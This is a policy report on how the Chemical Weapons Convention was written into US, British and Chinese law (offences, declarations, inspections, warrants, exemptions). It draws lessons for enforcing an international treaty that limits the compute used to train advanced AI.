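# Chemical Weapons Convention Implementing Laws and UN Resolution 1540 as Templates for AI Treaty Enforcement

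## How a treaty ban becomes law that binds companies and people

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans chemical weapons, entered into force on 29 April 1997. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted 193 member states as of December 2025. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, verifies that members comply. Until July 2023, much of its work was disarmament. That month the United States finished destroying the last of the declared stockpiles, which had totaled 72,304 tons across all countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. The OPCW now largely monitors ordinary industry, because many chemicals that can go into weapons also have everyday commercial uses.

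Much of the chemical industry is private, but a treaty binds states, so the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention needed a way to make the ban bind companies and their managers. They required every state party (a state that has joined the treaty and is bound by it) to write the ban into its own penal law, collect figures from chemical firms and let inspectors into their sites. An agreement limiting the training of advanced AI models would face the same problem, since companies do most of that training.

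In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, the UN Security Council ordered all states, whatever treaties they had joined, to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. A Council committee records what each state has enacted.

### Why the treaty alone does not support a prosecution

Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* begins "Each State Party to this Convention undertakes never under any circumstances", and the prohibitions that follow bind only states. If a company makes a toxic agent for a customer who means to poison people, other governments can complain that the company's home state failed to prevent it. But a prosecutor in that state cannot charge anyone with a chemical weapons offence or seek a sentence for it unless domestic law creates the offence and sets the penalty. Ordinary laws on murder or dangerous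 substances may cover some cases, but often only after someone has been harmed.

States differ in how treaties take effect in their courts. The United Kingdom has a dualist system, in which ministers can ratify a treaty but only Parliament can change the law, so judges cannot apply a new offence until Parliament passes an act. The Netherlands has a largely monist system, in which courts can directly apply any treaty provision whose content is fit to bind individuals, once the government has published the treaty. Lawyers say that such provisions have direct effect, or are self-executing.

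The contrast between monist and dualist states matters less for the CWC than one might expect. The treaty is a promise made by states, and it contains no prison term or fine for a judge in a monist state to apply. Criminal courts also commonly require that the law already made the act punishable when the accused did it (*nullum crimen sine lege*), and that the penalty be no heavier than the law then allowed (*nulla poena sine lege*). OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note from the Director-General to member states, says the treaty "is not self-executing". A monist state may be able to rely on the treaty's definitions without copying them into its own law, but its legislature still has to create the offence and fix the punishment.

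The Director-General raised the two Latin principles because they affect cooperation between states. A government that receives a request for evidence or extradition will often check that the act is a crime under both its own law and the requesting state's law (the rule of double criminality). The lack of a statute in one country can therefore stall a prosecution in another country that has passed one.

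The drafting can be quite simple. A year before the treaty entered into force, the commission preparing the OPCW circulated a model law that replaces the opening of Article I with "No person shall" and keeps nearly the same list of verbs. The drafters added "own" and "possess" so that the law would work against terrorists. They left the penalties to each state, but advised that they be severe enough to deter and noted that some national drafts already provided for life imprisonment.

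### The ban, the purpose test and the schedules

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars a state party from developing, producing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, making military preparations to use them, or helping anyone else do what the treaty forbids. The state must also destroy any chemical weapons and chemical weapons plants it has.

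Article II then defines chemical weapons by purpose rather than by a list of substances. Under this "general purpose criterion", any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. The same substance can therefore be lawful stock in one warehouse and a weapon in another. The definition also covers new toxic chemicals as soon as they are invented, because they do not have to be added to a list first.

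Because of this breadth, a prosecutor has to show something about purpose, which is hard to observe from outside. Quantity can be evidence of purpose. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010), a set of sample clauses for legislators, includes an optional clause requiring chemical traders to alert the authorities when they doubt a buyer's intentions. One warning sign it gives is an order larger than the buyer could plausibly use for a lawful purpose.

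Inspectors cannot visit every holder of every toxic substance, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, that determine who must report and who may be inspected. The schedules do not define the limits of the ban. The OPCW background paper gives the criteria for each schedule. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and that states developed or used mainly as weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals could be used to produce weapons and have some legitimate uses, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals could also be used to produce weapons, but industry makes them in bulk for significant legitimate uses.

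Schedule 1 chemicals have their own strict rules. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* for British firms, a country may produce no more than one tonne of them a year, chiefly at a single small government-approved facility, with up to 10 kilograms allowed at certain other approved sites. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine face lighter rules. For other chemicals, a site's duties depend on how much it handles in a year.

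| Category | Site declares its activity above | OPCW may routinely inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A* (toxic chemicals with the tightest threshold) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A (other toxic chemicals) | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B (precursors) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of any one chemical | 200 tonnes |
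| Other unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 figures cover production, processing and consumption, while the figures in the other rows cover production only. In most rows the inspection threshold is roughly seven to ten times the declaration threshold, so a fair number of firms report every year without becoming liable to routine inspection. The plants in the last two rows may handle no scheduled chemicals at all, but the regime covers them because their equipment might be capable of making weapons-related material.

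### What Articles VI and VII ask of a government

Article VI applies all this to industry. It gives states parties the right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, but each state must take the measures needed to ensure that nobody on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control, uses them for anything else. Each state must also submit an initial declaration to the OPCW within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force for it, submit a new one each year, and give inspectors access. The OPCW must avoid undue intrusion into lawful business and protect confidential information.

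A ministry cannot write such a declaration from its own files because firms hold the figures, and a firm with no legal duty to hand them over may decline. India's government made this point in the statement of reasons for its own bill, available on Indian Kanoon, which refers to data that officials would have to gather continuously from "industrial units scattered all over the country".

Article VII contains the three duties that matter most here. A state party must forbid "natural and legal persons", meaning people and companies, to do anything on its territory or under its jurisdiction that the treaty forbids to the state itself. It must enact penal legislation to that effect. It must also extend that legislation to its own nationals abroad, but here the text mentions only natural persons, so the treaty's minimum leaves it to the host state to deal with a company that breaks the ban through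 a plant in another country. Some states went further than the minimum. The 1998 OPCW note describes how Sweden gave its courts power over a crime against the treaty wherever it happened and whatever the offender's nationality, and how other states made it an offence to refuse inspectors entry, disable their instruments or damage their seals. The note also allows for administrative as well as criminal sanctions.

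The state must also name a National Authority, the office that deals with the OPCW and with other states parties. According to the OPCW's website, it can be a standalone agency or, in a country with hardly any chemical industry to declare, one or two people in an existing ministry. Nearly every state party has named one, but far fewer have passed full penal laws (OPCW, 2024).

Finally, each state party must tell the OPCW what laws and administrative measures it has adopted. The article sets no deadline or format for this report, and it does not specify the length of prison terms, the size of fines, or which court should hear a case. States parties were to act "in accordance with" their own constitutional processes. That wording made the article easier to accept in very different legal systems, but it left the OPCW with few standards for judging whether a law is too weak.

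### Routine and challenge inspections

In a routine inspection, OPCW inspectors visit a declared plant, compare what they find with the declaration and confirm that the activity there is lawful. They had made 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 states parties by the end of August 2025, according to the OPCW background paper. Because routine inspections cover only declared plants, they can miss activity that a government or company deliberately leaves undeclared.

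Under Article IX, a state party that suspects another of a breach can request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in that state, declared or not. It sends the request to the Director-General and the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, at the same time. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. It has no right to refuse, but it may shield sensitive equipment and information unrelated to the treaty and propose alternatives to full access to show its compliance.

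The Council can stop the inspection, but the voting rule makes this difficult. Within 12 hours of receiving the request, at least 31 of its 41 members (three quarters) must vote against the inspection on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part, and because the threshold counts all members, an absent or abstaining state in effect helps the inspection go ahead. Matters of substance ordinarily require a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes. If the Council had to approve each challenge inspection by that rule, 14 members could block one by withholding their votes. Under the actual rule, an inspection proceeds if 11 members decline to vote against it.

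The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed in July 2025 that no state party had ever requested a challenge inspection, and this was still true in October. It is hard to attribute this to states being deterred from cheating, because the OPCW documented numerous uses of chemical weapons in Syria after Syria joined the treaty, in some instances by the Syrian armed forces, and could never verify that Syria's declaration was complete. States have preferred to request missions arranged case by case, in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The Director-General's explanation is that the drafters had a different security and political environment in mind. A formal accusation probably also has drawbacks for the accuser, though the OPCW papers do not discuss this.

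Both kinds of inspection depend on domestic arrangements. As of 31 May 2025, 51 states parties had yet to designate the points where an inspection team may enter the country, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its inspectors could use, according to the OPCW update. Access to private sites also needs domestic rules, because the treaty gives inspectors a right against the state, while the site may belong to a company with its own rights under domestic law. The sample clauses in the OPCW kit address this by presuming that the owner consents. If the owner objects in time, the National Authority applies for a search warrant, which the court must grant if the treaty's conditions for an inspection are met. The owner may appeal, but the inspection goes ahead in the meantime.

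### What an AI treaty would ask of domestic law

The core of a treaty limiting advanced AI would probably be a limit on training compute, registration of large chip clusters, and access for inspectors. Each would need a domestic statute, for the same reasons that the Chemical Weapons Convention's requirements did.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It appeals to regulators because it is a single number that a developer can estimate in advance, and because more capable models have generally used more of it. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that bring extra duties. The Act does not forbid such training, but a treaty limit might.

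There are two common ways to estimate how many operations a training run takes. The first multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in actual use, and the running time. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The second, for standard language models, multiplies the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by roughly six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The data centre's operator holds the evidence for the first estimate and the developer holds the evidence for the second, and these are often different companies. An inspector with access to both sets of evidence could compare the estimates,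 which is a good reason for a statute to require both the operator and the developer to keep records.

Compute is harder to regulate than a chemical. An inspector can weigh a drum of chemicals, but would have to verify the number of operations from logs, chip counts and electricity records. A developer might also spread one training run over several sites or stages to keep each part under the limit, so the statute would have to define what counts as one run. As training methods improve, the same number of operations yields a more capable model, so a fixed limit permits more capable models each year. The CWC's states parties left the list of Schedule 1 chemicals unchanged until June 2020, 23 years after entry into force, but an AI limit could hardly go unchanged for that long.

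A compute limit, unlike the general purpose criterion, would apply to a training run whatever the developer meant to do with the model. This makes it more like the one-tonne ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals. Prosecutors would not have to prove intent, but training a dangerous model just below the limit would be lawful unless the statute also included a broader offence.

The closest chemical precedent for registering chip clusters is the rule for plants that handle no scheduled chemicals but must report because of what their equipment could make. Owners would likewise register clusters based on capacity, before anyone knew what they would be used to train. The national office would need powers to demand figures on chips, power supply and tenants.

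An AI treaty would need the same rules on presumed consent and warrants to give inspectors access, with stronger protection for secrets, since the trained model may be the most valuable thing on the site. If the drafters copied Article VII word for word, they would also copy its gap on companies abroad. The home state would have to apply its law to its own citizens who worked on a training run in another country, but would not have to apply it to the company. This gap would matter more for AI, because a developer can rent a data centre abroad far more easily than a chemical firm can build a plant there.

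## The United States: the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998

The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention three years before it admitted inspectors to its commercial chemical plants. The Senate consented to ratification by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty entered into force, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997). President Clinton ratified the treaty the next day. Congress passed the implementing law on 21 October 1998, the main regulations followed on 30 December 1999, and the OPCW first inspected American commercial plants in May 2000.

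### The Senate's conditions and the long delay

Ratification needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so the Clinton administration and the Senate worked out a resolution with 28 conditions, all binding on the President. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) described the resolution as being of "unusual breadth and scope".

Several conditions in the U.S. Senate (1997) resolution shaped the later Act. Before ratifying, the President had to certify that the government would obtain a search warrant if a site's owner refused an inspection, and that no sample taken in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory. Another condition stated that nothing in the treaty required or authorized legislation that the Constitution prohibits. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* hearings (1997), this was a reply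 to opponents who had claimed that the inspections would be unconstitutional.

The Senate also required the United States to withhold half of its annual contribution to the OPCW if an OPCW employee leaked an American firm's secrets and caused a loss, and the Director-General did not waive that person's immunity from lawsuits within 270 days. The United States would withhold the money until he did so or the injured firm was satisfied. The President had to certify every year that the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals were not significantly harming legitimate business. He also had to notify the Senate within ten days of any proposal to add a chemical to the schedules.

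One condition applies to more than chemical weapons. The Senate declared that it would consider agreements limiting American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties, which again require a two-thirds vote. If senators saw an AI agreement as arms control, they could insist on the same majority, which is 67 votes when every senator is present.

The Senate passed its implementing bill, S. 610, unanimously on 23 May 1997 (Congressional Research Service, 2001). Congress then combined the bill with sanctions on foreigners who helped Iran build ballistic missiles (Iran Watch, 1998), and Clinton vetoed the package in June 1998 because he objected to the sanctions. That October, Congress put S. 610 into an omnibus spending law (Public Law 105-277, Division I). Because the text was unchanged, one clause of the 1998 Act still refers to the "Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation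 Act of 1997". More seriously, the House and Senate never held the conference at which they might have dealt with objections to the bill's exceptions, as the Congressional Research Service (2002) pointed out.

The Commerce Department still had to write the rules for industry. It published its proposal, which appears in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, on 21 July 1999 and the final version five months later.

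The government could describe its own weapons and facilities in its initial declaration to the OPCW, but without the Act it could not require private firms to report. For three years, chemical companies in other countries bore the cost of inspections and the risk to their secrets, while their American competitors did not. Other governments also lacked complete American figures to compare with their own on chemical trade with the United States. Such a delay would do more harm to an AI treaty, because much of the industry is American and three years would cover several generations of models.

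### The offence and its penalties

Title II of the Act adds a chapter on chemical weapons to the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. 229 to 229F). The offence covers anyone who knowingly makes, acquires, transfers, receives, keeps or uses a chemical weapon. It also covers owning or possessing one, as the preparatory commission's model law had suggested. Congress added threats to use one, so prosecutors can act before anyone releases a chemical. Assisting, attempting and conspiring to commit the offence are also crimes.

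The Act's definition of a chemical weapon follows the treaty's general purpose criterion. It counts as toxic any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Read literally, the offence covers many household products if someone intends to do harm with them, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Bond v. United States* (2014).

Congress made a few adjustments for American practice. It listed capital punishment among the permitted law enforcement purposes, which keeps lethal injection outside the ban, and it protected pepper spray and chemical mace carried for self-defence. It also exempted government bodies and authorized persons holding chemical weapons that await destruction, and otherwise innocent people who seize or destroy a weapon in an emergency.

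Federal courts have jurisdiction over an offence committed in the United States by anyone, and over an offence abroad if the offender or the victim is a US national or the target is property that the federal government owns, leases or uses. The Act takes its definition of a national from immigration law, where the term means a citizen or another person who owes permanent allegiance to the country. Because this definition fits people and not companies, the Act would seem not to cover an American corporation that broke the ban through a foreign plant, with no American employee or victim and no conduct at home, and Article VII of the Convention leaves the same gap.

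A convicted person faces a fine, imprisonment "for any term of years", or both. If someone died as a result, the sentence is death or life imprisonment. The court must also order the offender to repay what the government spent on seizing, storing and destroying the material, and to forfeit any proceeds and property involved in the crime.

When a conviction would come too late, prosecutors can ask a court to freeze property before any indictment and without notice to the owner. The court can do so if there is probable cause to think the property would be forfeit on conviction and if urgent circumstances endanger someone's life or health. It must then issue a warrant to seize the property. The owner can defend against forfeiture by showing that the material had a permitted purpose and was of a suitable type and quantity. This shifts part of the difficult task of proving purpose from the prosecutor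 to the owner.

The Attorney General can sue instead of prosecuting. The government then has to prove only that a violation is more likely than not, and the penalty is up to $100,000 for each violation. The government can also seek an injunction against a prohibited act or preparations for one. The injunction clause is carelessly drafted, because it refers to conduct "prohibited" by the section on pepper spray, and that section prohibits nothing. After a hearing, the President can suspend or revoke a violator's right to export goods and technology, which would cost some companies far more than the civil penalty.

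### Reports from industry and the protection of trade secrets

The Act's other titles, codified from 22 U.S.C. 6701 onward, set up its administration. The State Department is the National Authority and works with the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and the Attorney General. Commerce deals with private industry through its Bureau of Industry and Security.

Title IV calls for regulations requiring anyone who produces, processes, consumes, imports or exports a chemical covered by the treaty to keep records and submit reports. Congress limited these reports to the minimum the OPCW needs and told agencies not to demand the same information twice. Willfully failing to keep a record or file a report is an offence, for which the Act set a civil penalty of up to $5,000. A knowing violation can also bring up to a year in prison.

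American firms worried more about what would happen to the information. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists the loss of trade secrets ahead of their other main concerns, which were legal liability, effects on trade and the cost of compliance. Congress exempted confidential business information from Freedom of Information Act requests. The government may still release it in the national interest, but it must first notify the firm and hold a hearing if the firm objects. Under the Implementation Act, officials and OPCW staff who willfully leak such information face up to five years in prison.

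The Act also makes the United States government liable for what international inspectors do. A company that believes an inspector took or disclosed its secrets can sue for compensation in federal court. It must first give a year's notice, during which the State Department tries to settle the matter through diplomacy. In court, the company must present enough evidence to support its claim that the inspection led to the leak. The government must then disprove the claim, and it cannot plead sovereign immunity.

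The government can try to recover what it paid from those responsible. A foreign inspector whose conduct led to a payout, or a foreign company that knowingly helped an inspector disclose the secrets, faces at least ten years of sanctions, including frozen assets and a ban on American bank loans. A foreign government that knowingly helped can face at least five years of sanctions, though the President may waive them on security grounds. Visa bans apply to the individuals involved and to their spouses and minor children.

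Of these protections, compensation from the home government would probably transfer best to AI, because it gives a company a reason to cooperate without requiring it to trust a foreign inspector. It would cost far more for AI, because anyone with enough computing power can use a stolen model, while a chemical process is valuable mainly to firms with plants to run it. A claim could run to billions of dollars.

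### Consent and warrants

OPCW inspectors may enter an American site only with the State Department's authorization. An FBI agent accompanies every team, but employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator may not join it. The Act gives no reason for excluding them, but Congress presumably wanted to reassure companies that a treaty inspection will not also be used to look for pollution or safety violations. Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors may not examine financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data, or any sales data except shipment data.

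The government must first ask the owner or operator for consent, who may refuse "for any reason or no reason", whereas the OPCW's sample clauses presume consent. Congress also barred the government from requiring anyone to waive constitutional rights under the Act as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. Officials therefore cannot use a grant or procurement contract to secure advance consent to treaty inspections. Under an AI law without this clause, the government might obtain consent that way from developers that want its business.

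If the owner refuses, the government needs a warrant, and the kind of warrant depends on the kind of inspection. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the current procedures in *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* and *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*. The table compares a routine inspection of a Schedule 2 plant with a challenge inspection of a private site.

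| | Routine inspection, Schedule 2 plant | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | Declared plants above the inspection threshold | Any site, declared or not |
| OPCW's notice to the government | 48 hours before the team reaches the plant | 12 hours before the team reaches the border |
| Owner's time to consent | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Warrant if the owner refuses | Administrative | Criminal |
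| What the government must show | The site is subject to inspection and the OPCW chose it properly | Probable cause |
| Maximum length, unless extended by agreement | 96 hours | 84 hours |

An administrative warrant requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry, but that a neutral plan for choosing workplaces can justify one. The Act applies this idea to treaty inspections. The government submits a sworn statement that the treaty is in force, that the plant must report and is open to inspection, and that the visit stays within the treaty's limits on purpose, length and frequency. For a Schedule 3 plant, the statement must also show that the OPCW picked the site at random, weighted by geography and by its information about the declared sites. If the statement covers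 the required points, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. The owner normally does not take part in the hearing.

A criminal warrant is much harder to obtain. The government needs probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime, and must describe exactly what it will search and seize. The evidence may have to come from the state that requested the inspection, and that state may be unwilling to reveal its intelligence to an American court. If its suspicion rests on an intercepted call it will not disclose, the judge may have to refuse the warrant even though the treaty entitles the OPCW to inspect.

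The treaty partly allows for this warrant rule. Its rules on challenge inspections require the greatest possible access, but they take into account a state's constitutional obligations on searches, seizures and property rights. They also allow up to 108 hours between the team's arrival in the country and its entry to the site. Together with the 12 hours' notice, that gives government lawyers up to five days to obtain the warrant. The rule could still defeat an inspection that other states considered justified.

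It is lawful to refuse consent to an inspection, but a person who willfully blocks or delays one that the Act authorizes, for example after a judge has issued a warrant, faces penalties. The maximum civil penalty, originally $25,000, is now $48,119, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations for Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999). The maximum for reporting or record-keeping failures has risen to $9,624. Both current amounts date from 2025 because the government cancelled the 2026 inflation adjustment, according to the Federal Register (2026).

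At the maximum daily rate, keeping inspectors out for a year would cost about $17.6 million. That could ruin a small chemical firm, but a large AI developer might accept the expense. The stronger sanctions are a possible year in prison for individuals who knowingly obstruct an inspection and the government's power to seek a federal court order to comply. A company that defied such an order would risk contempt of court.

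### One plant, from declaration to final report

Suppose a plant in Ohio consumes 15 tonnes of a Schedule 2 precursor a year, enough to require a declaration and make the plant subject to routine inspection. The company reports its past and expected activity to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the government includes the plant in its national declaration to the OPCW. The rules cover the previous three calendar years and the next one, so the company cannot escape inspection by cutting its use for a single year.

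The initial inspection should take place within a year of the declaration. If the OPCW notifies the State Department at 8 a.m. on a Monday, the department should send written notice to the owner and operator within six hours, by 2 p.m. The Bureau of Industry and Security separately sends its own notice and asks for consent, by fax under the regulations current to April 2026. If that request also arrives at 2 p.m., the company has until 6 p.m. to agree. If it refuses, the government has 38 hours to obtain a warrant before the inspectors can arrive at 8 a.m. on Wednesday. The bureau can also send an advance team, free of charge, to help the company prepare.

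On arrival, the inspectors receive a briefing of up to three hours on the plant's layout, operations, safety rules and the scheduled chemicals on site. They then have up to 96 hours to look at the production equipment, storage areas and waste handling, interview staff and take photographs. They check that the plant's use of the precursor matches its declaration, that nobody has diverted the chemical, and that the plant is not secretly making anything on Schedule 1. The head of the American escort team decides whether a request to see a particular room or document is reasonable. Inspectors need separate government authorization to see technology under arms export controls.

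The company must produce the records that support its declarations, including records of chemicals entering and leaving the plant, going back at least to the start of the previous calendar year. If a former owner kept the older records, the government can seek them from that owner. Records would matter even more at a data centre, because a finished training run leaves little else for an inspector to examine.

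If the inspectors ask for a sample, the company can provide one voluntarily or explain why it should not have to. The American escort can then require the sample in writing, but the company still chooses who takes it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the analysis may look only for undeclared scheduled chemicals, which limits what it can reveal about the manufacturing process.

Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors go over their written preliminary findings with the company and the escort team. During this first visit, the two teams also usually draft a facility agreement, which sets the procedures for later inspections. The OPCW decides how often to return based on the chemicals' toxicity, the quantities stored and how easily someone could convert the plant to make weapons, with a maximum of two inspections a year.

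When the OPCW's final report arrives, the company has at least seven working days to comment, and the bureau tells it about any corrections to its declaration. The company must report its own costs within 90 days of the inspection. The Act requires the President to report these costs to Congress every year, along with any suspected industrial espionage by inspectors.

### The President's power to refuse an inspection

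Section 307 of the Act allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the country if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. The power covers routine and challenge inspections at both private and government sites. Its only express limit is that a refusal must be consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons. The section does not require the President to give reasons or report to Congress.

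Supporters can point out that a rival government could request a challenge inspection of a site that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, such as a laboratory working on stealth aircraft, in the hope of learning about its work. The OPCW's Executive Council would struggle to gather the votes to stop the inspection, and an official who considers the site too sensitive for any foreign visitor might not trust the treaty's provisions for shielding equipment.

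The treaty gives a state no right to refuse an inspection. Article XXII also forbids reservations, by which a joining state would exempt itself from part of the treaty's articles. The Senate asserted a constitutional right to make reservations anyway, but it did not use it here, and none of its 28 conditions allowed the President to turn inspectors away. Congress added that power later, in an ordinary statute. Under a long-established rule of international law, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty. Section 307 can therefore protect the President in an American court, but it does not release the United States from its obligation to the other states parties.

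The Congressional Research Service reported that the treaty's supporters believed blocking a challenge inspection would violate one of the treaty's basic premises, and feared that similar laws in other countries would weaken it. The possibility of similar laws should worry American officials most. The U.S. Senate resolution orders the President to seek a challenge inspection urgently if persuasive information shows that another state is violating the treaty in a way that threatens American security. That state could refuse the inspection under its own version of section 307.

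As of October 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection, and there is no publicly known case of a President using the power to refuse a routine one. It is unclear whether other states copied the provision. A government would not necessarily need a statute to refuse a challenge inspection, and none has yet had to reveal whether it would. As of April 2002, nobody had introduced a bill in Congress to remove the exception, and it remains in the U.S. Code.

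The case for an exception like section 307 would be stronger for AI, since some large data centres handle both commercial and military work. Negotiators could write a narrow security exception into the treaty that requires any state using it to give reasons and offer other proof of compliance. If they left the question open, each legislature could write its own exception, and the broadest would probably set the standard.

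### The ban on sending samples abroad

The Act prohibits sending any sample that inspectors collect in the United States to a foreign laboratory. Congress was carrying out a promise that the Senate had required before ratification. A laboratory with enough time and equipment might learn commercial secrets from a sample, such as details of a catalyst, an impurity or a production method unrelated to weapons. An American company would have little control over a laboratory in another country, and a court there might not help it.

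The drawback of keeping samples in the United States is that other states may distrust the results. The OPCW prefers to analyse samples on site, but if it sends them elsewhere, the treaty requires the Director-General to choose at least two OPCW-approved laboratories to analyse them. Some approved laboratories are in the United States, so off-site analysis is still possible, but if another state accused the United States of making chemical weapons, every laboratory examining the samples would be on American soil. If Russia or Iran made the same rule, few people would believe a denial supported only by laboratories in that country.

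Under the State Department's regulations, the National Authority can also decide, after consulting other agencies, that a plant need not provide a sample because taking it would threaten national security. It can do this even when the inspection itself goes ahead, and it does not need a decision by the President. During a challenge inspection, the American escort may also negotiate limits on where inspectors take samples, how they analyse them and whether the samples leave the site.

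Unlike section 307, the export ban always applies, without a decision to activate it. It matters in practice only if inspectors want to send a sample out of the country, which is less likely because on-site analysis is usually preferred. There is no clear public record of how many other states have adopted the same ban. For AI, the equivalent of a sample might be a copy of training logs or part of a model, and developers would have good reason to demand that it stay in the country. Inspectors could test it on site with their own equipment, but other governments would need to trust that equipment.

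### The exemption for low-concentration mixtures

Section 402 exempts mixtures from reporting and routine inspection if they contain less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical. A firm may measure the concentration by volume or by total weight, whichever gives the lower figure. A mixture that is 82 per cent Schedule 3 chemical by weight but 78 per cent by volume is therefore exempt.

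Some exemption of this kind makes sense because scheduled chemicals appear in many ordinary products, and extracting a small amount from a dilute mixture can be difficult and expensive. Without a cut-off, firms that merely blend or package such products would have to report, and inspectors would spend time on sites that pose little risk. The treaty generally exempts low concentrations but leaves the details to guidelines that the member states adopt together. These guidelines take into account how easily someone could recover the chemical and the total amount present.

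The American limit for Schedule 3 is hard to fit into that scheme. A mixture that is 79 per cent one chemical is not dilute in any ordinary sense, and the Act ignores total quantity. A plant could produce 1,000 tonnes of this mixture, containing 790 tonnes of the scheduled chemical, without having to declare it, although that is nearly four times the inspection threshold. In May 2000, the treaty's member states adopted a guideline of 30 per cent for Schedule 3 chemicals and Schedule 2 precursors. American regulators cannot apply that figure to Schedule 3 mixtures between 30 and 80 per cent, because the Act forbids them to require reports on those mixtures.

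Firms can use this exemption every year without asking permission, so it operates more regularly than the other two, but less visibly. Before the common guideline, other states could choose their own limits, so coverage could be uneven even if none of them copied the American numbers. The exemption does not legalize weapons, since the criminal offence and challenge inspections still apply to mixtures below the limit. But without a declaration, officials may not know that the material exists.

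Congress fixed the percentages in the Act, so the Commerce Department cannot change them by regulation to match an international guideline. An AI law that set a compute threshold in its text would run into the same problem sooner. A legislature could instead require the regulator to follow the treaty's current threshold and give lawmakers a short period to object.

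## The United Kingdom and China: licences, declarations and local inspectors

The UK's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* allows the Secretary of State to amend it by order, without a new act of Parliament, to match an amendment of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An order that changes only the Act's list of Schedule 1 chemicals stands unless either House votes to annul it. Both Houses must approve any other such order beforehand.

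The Act came into force on 16 September 1996, seven months before the Convention. Later that year Ian Lang, the minister in charge of trade, told the UK Parliament that anyone producing, holding or using the most toxic chemicals now needed a licence. China's government had issued its own regulations on 27 December 1995. Both countries therefore had rules for industry when the Convention took effect, eighteen months before the American Act.

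In most other respects the two systems differ. Britain has a statute, and a minister must report on it to Parliament every year, while in China a ministry runs a permit system through provincial and local offices. Proposals for an AI treaty usually need China as well as the United States, so it matters how the Chinese government makes companies comply with a treaty of this kind and how much of that process outsiders can see.

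### The British offences and their reach

Section 2 of the British Act forbids anyone to use, develop, produce, possess or help transfer a chemical weapon, or to make military preparations to use one. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The Act's definition of a weapon follows the treaty's general purpose criterion. A person accused of use, possession or transfer has a defence if they prove that they had no reason to suspect the object was a chemical weapon, or that they told the authorities promptly once they suspected it.

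Section 11 covers premises and equipment and carries the same maximum sentence. It applies to anyone who builds a plant intending it to produce chemical weapons, and to an occupier who lets someone else build or install one on his land with that intention. A similar clause in an AI law would cover a data centre owner who deliberately hosts an illegal training run, but probably not one who avoids asking what the tenants are doing.

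Section 2 of the Act goes further than the treaty requires, applying anywhere in the world to British nationals, Scottish partnerships and companies incorporated in the United Kingdom. This closes the gap that Article VII and the American Act leave for companies that break the ban through a foreign plant. Parliament did not extend section 11 in the same way, so prosecutors could charge a British firm that built a weapons plant overseas only if its work was also an offence under section 2, such as developing a weapon. When a company commits an offence, any director who agreed to it or whose neglect led to it is also guilty.

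Prosecutors in England, Wales and Northern Ireland need their Attorney General's consent to bring a charge under either section. For the lesser offences they need the consent of the Secretary of State, whose department also runs the licensing system.

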